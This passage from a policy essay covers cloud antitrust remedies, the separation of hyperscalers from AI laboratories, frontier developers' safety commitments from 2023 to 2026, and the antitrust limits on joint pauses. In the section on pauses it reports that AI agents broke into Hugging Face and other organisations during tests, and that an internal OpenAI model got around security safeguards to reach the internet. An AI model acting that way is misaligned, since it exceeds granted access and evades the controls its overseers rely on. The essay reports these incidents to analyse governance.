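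Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, argue that AI needs both antitrust enforcement and structural separation. Antitrust cases take years, and the US Supreme Court has narrowed the doctrines that a cloud customer would probably rely on. A cloud company could charge rival AI developers so much for chips that they couldn't match its own laboratory's prices. Internet providers brought a similar complaint against AT&T, which sold them wholesale lines at high prices and its own retail service at a low one. The Court ruled that AT&T had no antitrust duty to sell them the lines, and so no duty to offer terms on which they could compete. Customers may also hesitate to sue a company whose chips they need.

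### What each remedy would change

Non-discrimination rules change the terms on which owners serve customers. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025), a blueprint for US legislation from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, proposes that cloud companies offer similar customers the same access, prices and quality for any lawful and reasonable use. They could no longer reserve scarce chips for favoured customers or use a customer's private data to copy its products. A common-carrier duty would also require them to serve everyone who asked. The blueprint would ban discounts for customers who commit to future spending, because these make it expensive to leave. But such commitments also help smaller clouds borrow money for new data centres, so the ban could slow the growth of some competitors it is meant to help.

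Interoperability rules make it cheaper for customers to switch clouds. A customer that switches today may have to rewrite software, retrain staff and pay "egress fees" to take its data out. Ramzanali would abolish the fees and have an agency decide which services must work together. A life-science company could then keep its data with Amazon, train a model on CoreWeave's cheaper chips and run it on Google's cloud. But a customer that one cloud had refused for good reason could also move to another more quickly.

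Limits on exclusive investment deals would separate a developer's funding from its supply of compute. By 2025 Microsoft had put nearly $14 billion into OpenAI, while Amazon had put $8 billion and Google at least $2 billion into Anthropic. Deals like these can commit the developer to spending on the investor's cloud or give the investor confidential information. Without such terms a developer could choose freely among cloud providers, though it might raise less money, because investors are partly paying to gain a cloud customer. AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* also suggests barring chip designers from investing in AI developers. That would affect Nvidia, which has backed both OpenAI and Anthropic.

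Merger control stops companies from gaining power through acquisitions but does nothing about power they already have. The hyperscalers built their fleets mainly by buying chips, which no merger authority reviews. Acquisitions have mattered more in linking cloud providers to AI laboratories. Ramzanali reports that Microsoft bought 21 AI companies in the decade to 2023 and Google's parent company, Alphabet, bought 18.

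Structural separation removes the conflict of interest. Under the Hepburn Act of 1906, US railways could not carry goods from companies in which they had a stake, so they had no goods of their own to favour. Narechania and Sitaraman prefer separation partly because it is easy to enforce. A regulator only has to check whether a company is in the forbidden business, whereas a non-discrimination rule requires it to examine individual prices and waiting times. They would still use both kinds of rule, because a cloud company with no AI laboratory could overcharge customers or turn them away for other reasons.

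Divestiture is the sale or spin-off that puts separation into effect. The Open Markets Institute's *Engineering the Cloud Commons* calls for dominant technology companies to divest their cloud businesses, which would then operate independently. A continuing ban would also be necessary to stop the new cloud company from setting up its own laboratory.

Opponents expect a break-up to be costly. American Action Forum's *Dark Clouds Ahead* argues that the current structure lowers costs and makes cloud companies more efficient, and that regulators should use existing antitrust law against specific bad practices. Ramzanali replies that shareholders might gain from a break-up, because some customers avoid renting from a competitor and investors often value conglomerates at less than the sum of their parts. But a gain for shareholders wouldn't show that two separate companies could provide compute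 as cheaply as one.

### Where the Vanderbilt blueprint draws the line

Ramzanali's draft bill would give companies 12 months to separate cloud infrastructure from AI models, AI applications and finished software. It would treat a stake of 25% as control, and would forbid smaller stakes that gave the holder competitively sensitive information or influence over strategy. The legality of Google's stake in Anthropic, which Ramzanali puts at 14%, might therefore depend on whether it gave Google such information or influence. The two new companies could not share staff or directors. A cloud company could still use AI to improve its own operations.

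The bill would not cover private clouds, which is computing infrastructure that a company uses only for itself. Meta, one of the five largest owners of AI compute, could therefore keep both its data centres and its laboratory. Ramzanali accepts this gap because companies of every size run their own machines and a rule covering them all would be hard to administer.

The exemption also lets other companies avoid separation. SpaceX trains Grok and rents chips to Anthropic, and the bill has no minimum size that would excuse a newcomer to the cloud business. If leasing most of a data centre to one customer counted as cloud computing, SpaceX would have to give up either its laboratory or its rental business. It could comply by taking its chips back from Anthropic, which would leave an independent developer with less compute. Companies with huge cloud revenues would have more reason to keep renting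 out compute.

### The AT&T settlement of 1956

A US antitrust settlement in 1956 imposed something like structural separation on AT&T, which had a monopoly on long-distance telephone calls. AT&T agreed to stay out of every industry except telecommunications and to license more than 7,800 patents without charge. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) cites research that found a 15% rise in follow-on innovation outside telecommunications, much of it from small and medium-sized companies. The paper also links the settlement to the birth of the American semiconductor industry.

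The 15% is better evidence for sharing technology than for separation, because the economists attribute it to the patents. Keeping AT&T out of other industries probably helped, since new companies could build on its inventions without having to compete with it. But the two measures took effect together, so their effects are hard to tell apart. A close equivalent in AI would force a hyperscaler to give up its laboratory and share the laboratory's methods.

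AT&T's history also complicates the safety argument. Its monopoly profits helped pay for Bell Labs, where researchers could pursue basic science without immediate commercial pressure. AT&T also held back inventions that it thought might harm its business, including the answering machine. A dominant company can slow a technology down, but AT&T did so to protect its revenue. A company with that motive might release a dangerous product if it was profitable.

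### What the authorities have done

In January 2025, US Federal Trade Commission staff published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. According to Ramzanali's summary, the staff found that the partnerships had features of acquisitions, such as revenue sharing and rights of control, and that cloud companies gave partners better prices. One hyperscaler had moved a start-up down the queue for scarce chips to serve a large AI partner. Commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissented in part. Discourse Magazine reports that they objected to the study's limited scope and its speculation about future harm. The report did not include any charges or orders for changes.

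The EU's Digital Markets Act imposes special duties on companies that the European Commission designates as "gatekeepers". In November 2025 the Commission opened investigations into whether Amazon and Microsoft should be designated for their cloud services. The Act can cover cloud computing, but Manganelli (2026), in *Gatekeepers in the Cloud*, notes that no hyperscaler had been designated for its cloud and blames the Act's design. Its tests suit a platform that connects two groups, as an app store does with developers and users, whereas a cloud company supplies businesses that then serve their own customers.

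Britain's Competition and Markets Authority finished a separate cloud investigation in July 2025 and recommended a further inquiry into whether Amazon and Microsoft should face special rules. In its work on AI, the authority had identified an "interconnected web" of more than 90 partnerships and investments involving six large technology companies. In December 2025, Kirkwood (2025), in *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power*, reported that the authority had not yet formally acted on its AI work. She also found that inquiries into Nvidia in several countries had largely stalled, and that governments' plans to build AI infrastructure with the company could weaken them further.

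The US Justice Department's investigation of Nvidia, which began under President Biden, is still active and now includes the company's $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Nvidia announced the purchase in September 2026 and expects to complete it in the first half of 2027. According to a Reuters report carried in NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, officials want to know whether owning the site would give Nvidia control of a main channel through which developers get AI models. Nvidia says Hugging Face will continue to work with other chip and cloud companies. The department hasn't said whether it will challenge the deal.

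Buying the site wouldn't change who owns any large stock of chips, but Nvidia could use it to steer developers towards models that run best on its hardware. Because anyone can copy published weights to another site, Nvidia's hold over developers would depend mostly on habit and convenience. Nvidia has far more leverage over chips. Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?* says investigators have also looked into whether Nvidia offered more AI chips to customers who bought its networking equipment and its processors based on technology from the start-up Groq.

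Antitrust authorities cannot always reach the markets where concentration is worst. Akimitsu argues that they have little power over chip packaging and lithography because the dominant suppliers are abroad. If a separated cloud company still had to buy from the same few suppliers, a shortage would affect all its customers even if it treated them fairly.

### Separating Google's cloud from DeepMind

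Google, for example, rents chips to Anthropic and competes with it through DeepMind. Epoch estimates that Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and that DeepMind was using about 1.6 million of them. If half of Google's compute served cloud customers, as the company has said of its machine-learning compute, that was roughly 2.5 million, which leaves about 900,000 for other internal work.

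Suppose Google sells the cloud business with its 2.5 million chips, while DeepMind stays with Google and keeps the chips it uses. Ramzanali's exemption for private clouds would allow this. The buyer would have no reason to favour DeepMind over Anthropic, so rivals might get better terms, but they would have no more chips to rent than before.

A stricter separation would transfer all the data centres to the new cloud company and make DeepMind rent from it. Rivals could then bid for the chips that DeepMind uses. If DeepMind lost a fifth of them, another developer could gain about 317,000 H100-equivalents, roughly half of what SpaceXAI was using. This would redistribute chips among users without changing the total.

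DeepMind would also have to pay full price for its compute. Renting 1.6 million H100-equivalents would cost between $27 billion and $42 billion a year at the hourly rate of $1.95 to $3 each that Anthropic appears to have paid. If Google still owned DeepMind, the rest of Google's business could help pay. If Google had to sell DeepMind too, the laboratory would need investors or enough customers of its own. A laboratory can earn that much, since Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $46 billion in the second quarter of 2026, but few have.

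The number of frontier developers would initially stay at five, since DeepMind already counts as one. It could rise to six if another company used fairer access to compute to catch up, or fall to four if DeepMind couldn't afford to rent compute. Fairer access alone is unlikely to produce many new frontier developers, because a new developer would still need billions of dollars.

The strict version would also change who could refuse to run a dangerous workload. If DeepMind became a tenant, as OpenAI and Anthropic already are, three of the five developers would run on chips that an outside company could switch off. Under the milder version, only Google could switch off DeepMind's chips.

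### Effects on safety

The FTC staff's findings give good reason to think that cloud companies favour their partners when chips are scarce. A hyperscaler with its own laboratory has a similar motive to favour it, and could refuse compute to a rival for commercial reasons while calling the refusal a safety measure. Separating the cloud business from the laboratory would remove that motive, so the refused developer and the public would have more reason to trust the decision. It is uncertain whether separated clouds would enforce safety rules well, because a cloud company with no laboratory would depend even more on its largest customers.

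Common-carrier duties, which would make a cloud accept every lawful and reasonable use, could also force it to host a training run that its own experts consider reckless, unless the law sets a safety limit. The Vanderbilt blueprint would make cloud companies verify foreign customers' identities, but would drop a proposed requirement to report on the training of large models. Civil-liberties and research groups had argued that the requirement was hard to administer and didn't reflect proven risks. Narechania and Sitaraman mention other options, such as licensing everyone who uses AI at the cloud level or making clouds liable for what their customers do. Liability would encourage clouds to screen customers, but they might reject small or unfamiliar ones to be safe.

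Separation might also increase the number of developers in the race. The FTC staff's example shows that a start-up lost access to chips, but not that it would have reached the frontier with them. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, extra teams add danger mainly when cutting corners greatly improves their chances of winning. Any agreement to slow down would also involve more parties, and competition law may restrict such agreements anyway. But a laboratory that had to pay full rent for compute might run fewer experiments and advance more slowly.

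The evidence on safety budgets is just as indirect. Corrigan notes that competition reduces profits, leaving companies less money for research. He cites a well-known study in which competition increased innovation up to a point and then reduced it. Those findings concern innovation in general, so the idea that a laboratory under pressure would cut its safety work first is a guess. Wealthy parent companies may fund more safety research, but they can also fund larger training runs, and separation would make both harder to subsidise.

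## What frontier developers have agreed and kept to, 2023–2026

Supporters of concentration expect a few rivals to reach and keep safety agreements more easily than many would. Only a few companies have been able to build frontier models since 2023, and they have made enough promises to test that expectation. The promises fall into four grades of cooperation:

- In a shared statement, developers endorse the same aims and each decides how to act on them.
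- In sharing information, they tell one another things that rivals couldn't otherwise see, such as a newly found flaw in a model.
- Under a common standard, every developer has to pass the same test or follow the same rule.
- Under joint restraint, each developer gives up something it would otherwise have done because the others do so too.

The race and cartel models describe joint restraint, in which companies cooperate by giving up an advantage. Signing a statement demands so little that fifty companies could do it almost as easily as five. A promise is better evidence of cooperation if it binds the company, if outsiders can check it, and if keeping it requires a large sacrifice.

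### The first promises

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Among other things, they promised to have outside experts test their models before release, to share information about risks and to protect unreleased model weights from theft. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024. The commitments carried no penalties for breaking them and did not limit how fast a company could advance.

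*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on their public disclosures, using a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. Companies averaged 17% on protecting model weights, and 11 of them scored zero on it. Security work that a company kept secret earned no credit, so a zero means only that the public had no evidence the company had kept its promise.

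Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, and in March 2025 the members signed an agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. This goes further than a joint statement, although outsiders can't tell how much the members share. This kind of cooperation is also comparatively easy, because a company loses little by warning its rivals about a new kind of attack.

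Two months before the forum began, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) raised the possibility of a much more demanding agreement, in which leading developers would collectively limit how much frontier capability grew each year, with the backing of a new international organisation. It suggested that companies could start by voluntarily adopting some of what such an organisation might later require. Neither the White House commitments nor the forum included such a limit.

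At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Zhipu AI from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates, made commitments about the risks of their models. Each promised to publish a framework defining the risks it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that level. But each company would choose its own thresholds and judge whether it had reached them.

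In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) described company frameworks like these as often vague, thinly justified and explicitly preliminary. He defended them as early versions that companies could improve through use, as they do their products. He thought waiting for mature risk management could take decades.

Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by 2025. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored only 52%. Hardly any of the companies had specified which capabilities would trigger their promised pause in development. The scores measure written policies, and a company with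 a weak policy might still behave carefully.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published its safety documentation about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was honouring them, and nobody had the authority to settle the dispute.

### Rules in Europe and an exchange of tests

In July 2025, the European Union published a common code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how developers can show that they comply with the AI Act. The Act applies to any company offering such models in the EU. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainties and went well beyond the Act.

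Meta is still bound by the EU AI Act even though it refused to sign the code. Business Standard notes that the Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to assess and reduce risks, test their models against attack and report serious incidents. Companies that break these rules face fines. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. So the standards that bind developers most firmly come from legislatures, which could still impose them if there were many more developers.

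Even a binding standard can be weak if companies write the details. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote one framework for California's law while keeping its own separate safety policy. He doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game.

OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and published the results in August 2025. Anthropic found, for example, that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its o3 model to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of questions in a test of whether models invent facts.

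The exchange let a knowledgeable rival check each company's safety claims, at some risk of embarrassment to both. But the models were already on sale, and neither company could delay the other's next release. Their cooperation also had limits. Shortly before the results came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude over an alleged breach of its terms, but still allowed access for safety tests.

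### Promises that depended on rivals

Several companies reserved the right to relax their safeguards if rivals went ahead without similar ones. Anthropic's October 2024 policy allowed it to lower its requirements if a rival was about to build a dangerous model without equivalent protection. OpenAI adopted a similar clause in April 2025 for cases where a rival had released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to remain more protective than the rival.

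The reasoning behind these clauses is that one company's safeguards achieve little once a careless rival has made the same danger available. But the clauses also let the least careful developer release all the others from their promises. This supports the case for having few developers. If each developer has an independent 90% chance of keeping its safeguards through a given year, the chance that all of them do is 59% with five developers (0.9⁵) and 35% with ten.

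Anthropic had made a firmer promise in 2023, to pause training if its safety measures couldn't keep up with its models. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The leading team in Armstrong and colleagues' race model behaves similarly, taking only as many safety precautions as its lead allows. Anthropic had a reputation for caution and only a handful of serious rivals, yet it wasn't willing to keep an unconditional promise to stop.

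### Pauses by single companies

Companies have delayed models without an agreement. In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff feared that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, ordered almost a week of further tests, and the company released the model after concluding that it was less capable than feared, according to a Bloomberg account in Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025). Anthropic held back a much stronger model, Mythos, from February to June 2026. Amodei later wrote that the delay had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

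The pauses became more frequent after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the disclosures that followed. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations. Meta and Google also reported that their models had broken into other companies during tests.

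OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, and Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, an internal OpenAI model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns. OpenAI has since said the pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*. Outsiders can't measure that competitive loss, though they could see that a planned product was not released.

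These pauses are evidence against the claim that competition makes restraint impossible. They are weaker evidence that rivals can coordinate, because OpenAI didn't make its pause conditional on anyone else's. OpenAI said it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards.

### The call to slow down

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They wrote that each company was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

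On September 12, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown agents pursuing targets that nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet. He proposed three steps:

1. Each developer would give outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's.
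2. Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law made this difficult.
3. Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify them.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Amodei also made clear that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

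The leaders of three rival developers endorsed the essay, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*. Sam Altman agreed that pacing was needed and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators on the same terms. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the essay's direction was right but its details needed work. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". He then added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. In that case, the public would see fewer dangerous products, but the race to build more capable systems would continue.

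Three days after the essay appeared, Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and noted that Meta had delayed a Muse model over its own safety and security concerns. Meta was using about a sixth of the compute that Epoch AI attributes to the five leading developers, so a slowdown without Meta would leave out a substantial competitor.

International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were discussing a new body that could set common standards. Such a body could set checkpoints for developers to meet as their models became more powerful. In *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, Kitson (2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the three companies had been working together on safety for several weeks, and that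 this mattered more than getting an antitrust exemption first. He compared the effort to aviation, where competitors have cooperated on safety for decades. The talks show that a few companies can start negotiating quickly, but the three had not published a common standard by the end of November, when OpenAI was still calling for one.

### Embedded evaluators

The promise to admit outside evaluators matters because joint restraint depends on detecting cheating quickly. An evaluator inside the company could learn of a forbidden training run long before a competitor saw the resulting model.

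Anthropic began admitting evaluators in October. Six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can demand narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing the redacted material. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* also describes two lower tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish.

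These terms are better than the ones the companies first wanted. Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. The companies choose their own evaluators. thezvi considers the arrangements useful but says they fall short of the employee-like access that both companies promised.

Anthropic has called for a slower pace, but METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with help from AI. METR based its published estimate on internal data and interviews with staff. Such work helps with verification, but to support an agreement among rivals, evaluators would need similar access to every developer and permission to tell each of them whether the others were complying.

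### The White House accord

On September 29, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The signers included all five leading developers, even Meta, which had rejected the European code. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, which own much of the compute the developers rent, did not sign.

Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Its text, reproduced in part by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, commits each company to four layers of control:

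- monitoring of its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including whether they break into other systems
- an internal team to check that this monitoring works
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board to oversee the rest

The signatories also agreed to meet and develop common standards, and accepted that it might make sense to turn the measures into law later. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is not yet a common auditor or a single way to test a model. A company could choose a lenient auditor, and the accord would not require it to delay a model.

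Zuckerberg welcomed the accord as "a significant positive step". The contrast with his response to Amodei suggests that Meta objects more to a collective slowdown than to outside scrutiny. It also suggests that rivals could all sign the accord because none of them had to change its research plans.

On December 3, the White House and the companies set deadlines for the accord. By the end of December, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027. The companies "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same day, according to CNA. These deadlines make the accord easier to check because outsiders can see whether a company has named an auditor, although they can't see whether the auditor has enough access.

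### Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's proposed limit

Anthropic gave up more in the autumn of 2026, when it postponed pretraining of its next model, the first and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei announced the dates on November 30 and said the company would use the time to improve security and alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he called the delay substantial because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

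A six-week pause would use up about half of a three-month lead over a rival. METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, so the pause might sacrifice as much improvement as a twelve-week pause would have a year earlier. The actual loss is probably smaller, because smaller-scale research continued and made up for some of the lost time, as UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes. The company also moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work and planned to move more than 100 others.

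Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. Anthropic also decides when its security and alignment are good enough. But Anthropic had already told investors in its October prospectus about a delay of more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus could bring legal penalties, so Anthropic probably postponed something, even if outsiders can't check the exact dates.

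Anthropic has also adopted a waiting period for recursive self-improvement. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Work on safety, alignment and security is exempt, and Anthropic decides which work qualifies. Amodei presents the rule as an experiment, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

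He wants the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days from every frontier developer. Anthropic released new models on September 22 and November 9, 48 days apart. A 14-day wait covers less than a third of that interval, while even a 60-day wait would exceed it. The rule Anthropic has adopted on its own is thus much milder than the one it would accept if its rivals had to follow it too.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still regards a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. He would instead let a qualified agency block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He prefers this to a cap on compute but has not proposed specific thresholds.

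OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours later. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, called for a limit on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. The limit would rise as safety techniques and human capabilities improved, and developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold. The first threshold would concern whether people can still monitor what models are doing. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* quotes the company as saying it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender control of the future.

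OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, which is another way of expressing the text-prediction loss used by Gundlach and colleagues. If a model gives the tokens that actually come next probabilities of p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. A better model has a lower perplexity, but the score also depends on how a laboratory divides text into tokens. If it joined those tokens into pairs, the same model would give each correct pair a probability of 1/16 and have a perplexity of 16.

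Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while its systems became much more capable. OpenAI has promised to publish its figures, but outsiders can't reproduce them because they come from its internal code. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* adds that the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it.

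Three and a half years after OpenAI first raised the idea of a collective limit, developers have begun to discuss how to measure one. Amodei has welcomed perplexity as a step towards a common measure. He would leave enforcement to the law, whereas Altman and Brockman describe standards agreed among laboratories and give governments no particular role.

### Small numbers and other explanations

The record contains several kinds of cooperation but no established case of joint restraint.

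| Agreement or action | Grade | Binding? | Outside verification | Cost to the companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Shared statement | No | Limited to public disclosures | Low |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Shared statement | No | Published frameworks only | Low |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement, 2025 | Shared information | Terms not public | None | Probably low |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Common standard | Yes, through the AI Act | EU regulators | Moderate |
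| OpenAI–Anthropic tests, 2025 | Shared information | No | By each other | Low |
| White House accord, 2026 | Shared statement, with standards planned | No | Auditors due by December 31 | Unclear |
| OpenAI's September pause, 2026 | Restraint by one company | No | Limited | Possibly high |
| Anthropic's training delay, 2026 | Restraint by one company | No | Limited | Up to six weeks or more |

The small number of frontier developers can't alone explain the change in 2026, because there were also only a handful during the three years when cooperation stayed shallow. It may still have helped. Three companies could start talks within weeks, and the White House could bring all the leading American developers into one accord. Either would be harder with fifty developers.

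The security incidents fit the timing better. OpenAI's pauses followed failures in its own systems, and Amodei cited the Hugging Face attack as one of his two reasons for proposing a slower pace. He denies that an incident caused Anthropic's later delay, although the months of incidents may have made the delay easier to justify. Incidents don't explain everything either, because companies responded to them differently. Google disclosed break-ins of its own in September, then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic also kept releasing frontier models.

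Public and political pressure grew too. Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Companies that compete for a small pool of researchers have reason to respond to such criticism. Amodei claims that when recruits tell rival companies they chose Anthropic for a safety practice, those rivals become more interested in adopting it. Politics may also have influenced the timing of his proposals for legislation. *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report, notes that the Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027.

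Commercial interest is harder to separate from caution. Better security protects Anthropic's model weights, its most valuable property, as well as the public. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the dates of the delay, eleven days after the company went public. Index funds that had to buy the stock may have caused part of the rise, so it is poor evidence of what investors thought of the delay. Critics accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that would protect it from competitors. Amodei's proposed law would exempt smaller companies, which weakens that charge, though a newcomer would face the full requirements once it reached the frontier.

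Developers outside the American agreements limit what even successful coordination could achieve. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments, but DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot were not among the original signatories, and no Chinese developer signed the White House accord. Amodei says the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. So if all five American developers stopped at the same level, Chinese developers might reach it within a year, though they might take longer if they could no longer distil the newest American models.

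## Whether competition law permits rivals to slow down together

Even if every American frontier developer wanted to slow down, their lawyers might advise them not to agree to do it together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, bans agreements among companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Anthropic could lawfully postpone its own training, as it did in November 2026, but promising OpenAI that delay in return for a matching one might have been illegal.

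### How a pause resembles a cartel

A cartel raises prices by selling less. Developers that paused together would release fewer new models, and new models normally take customers from rivals and push down the price of older ones. A joint delay could therefore let the developers charge more for their existing models while saving money on training. Customers would pay those higher prices even if the developers acted purely out of caution.

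*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts assess agreements among competitors in two ways. They condemn a few kinds, such as price-fixing and bare agreements to limit output, "per se", meaning without considering the reasons for them. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. The choice of test often decides the case, and Felstead thinks courts could condemn a formal agreement to pause per se.

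Developers would ask a court to apply the rule of reason, and it might agree. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court declined to treat a limit on televised college football games as automatically illegal, because a sports league can't exist without some agreements among competitors. But it then struck down the limit under the rule of reason.

Courts may not count safety as a benefit when they judge an agreement between rivals. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the defence as contrary to the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition produces better results. AI developers would therefore have to argue that their agreement improved competition. They could argue this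 for a common safety test, which helps customers compare models, but hardly for a pause. Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient about AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on people who never bought the product.

Few companies would want to test whether competition law permits a joint slowdown. Customers who win an antitrust case receive three times their losses, and they can collect the whole sum from any one participant. If a pause cost customers $1 billion, a single developer could owe $3 billion. State attorneys general can also sue, even if federal officials decide not to.

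### What existing protections cover

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects companies that do research together. Courts must judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason, and members that notify the government of the venture are liable only for actual damages, not triple damages. Developers could use the Act to set up a shared laboratory for alignment research. But the law firm Holland & Knight says the Act only partly protects pacing agreements. Its definition of a joint venture excludes most agreements that restrict members' research outside the venture, as a pause would.

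A company can also describe its plans to the Justice Department and request a business-review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to object. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also enforces antitrust law, issues similar advisory opinions. A letter could address the details of a particular safety agreement. It wouldn't prevent a customer or a state from suing, though courts may find the agencies' guidance persuasive, according to a legal briefing published by Mondaq.

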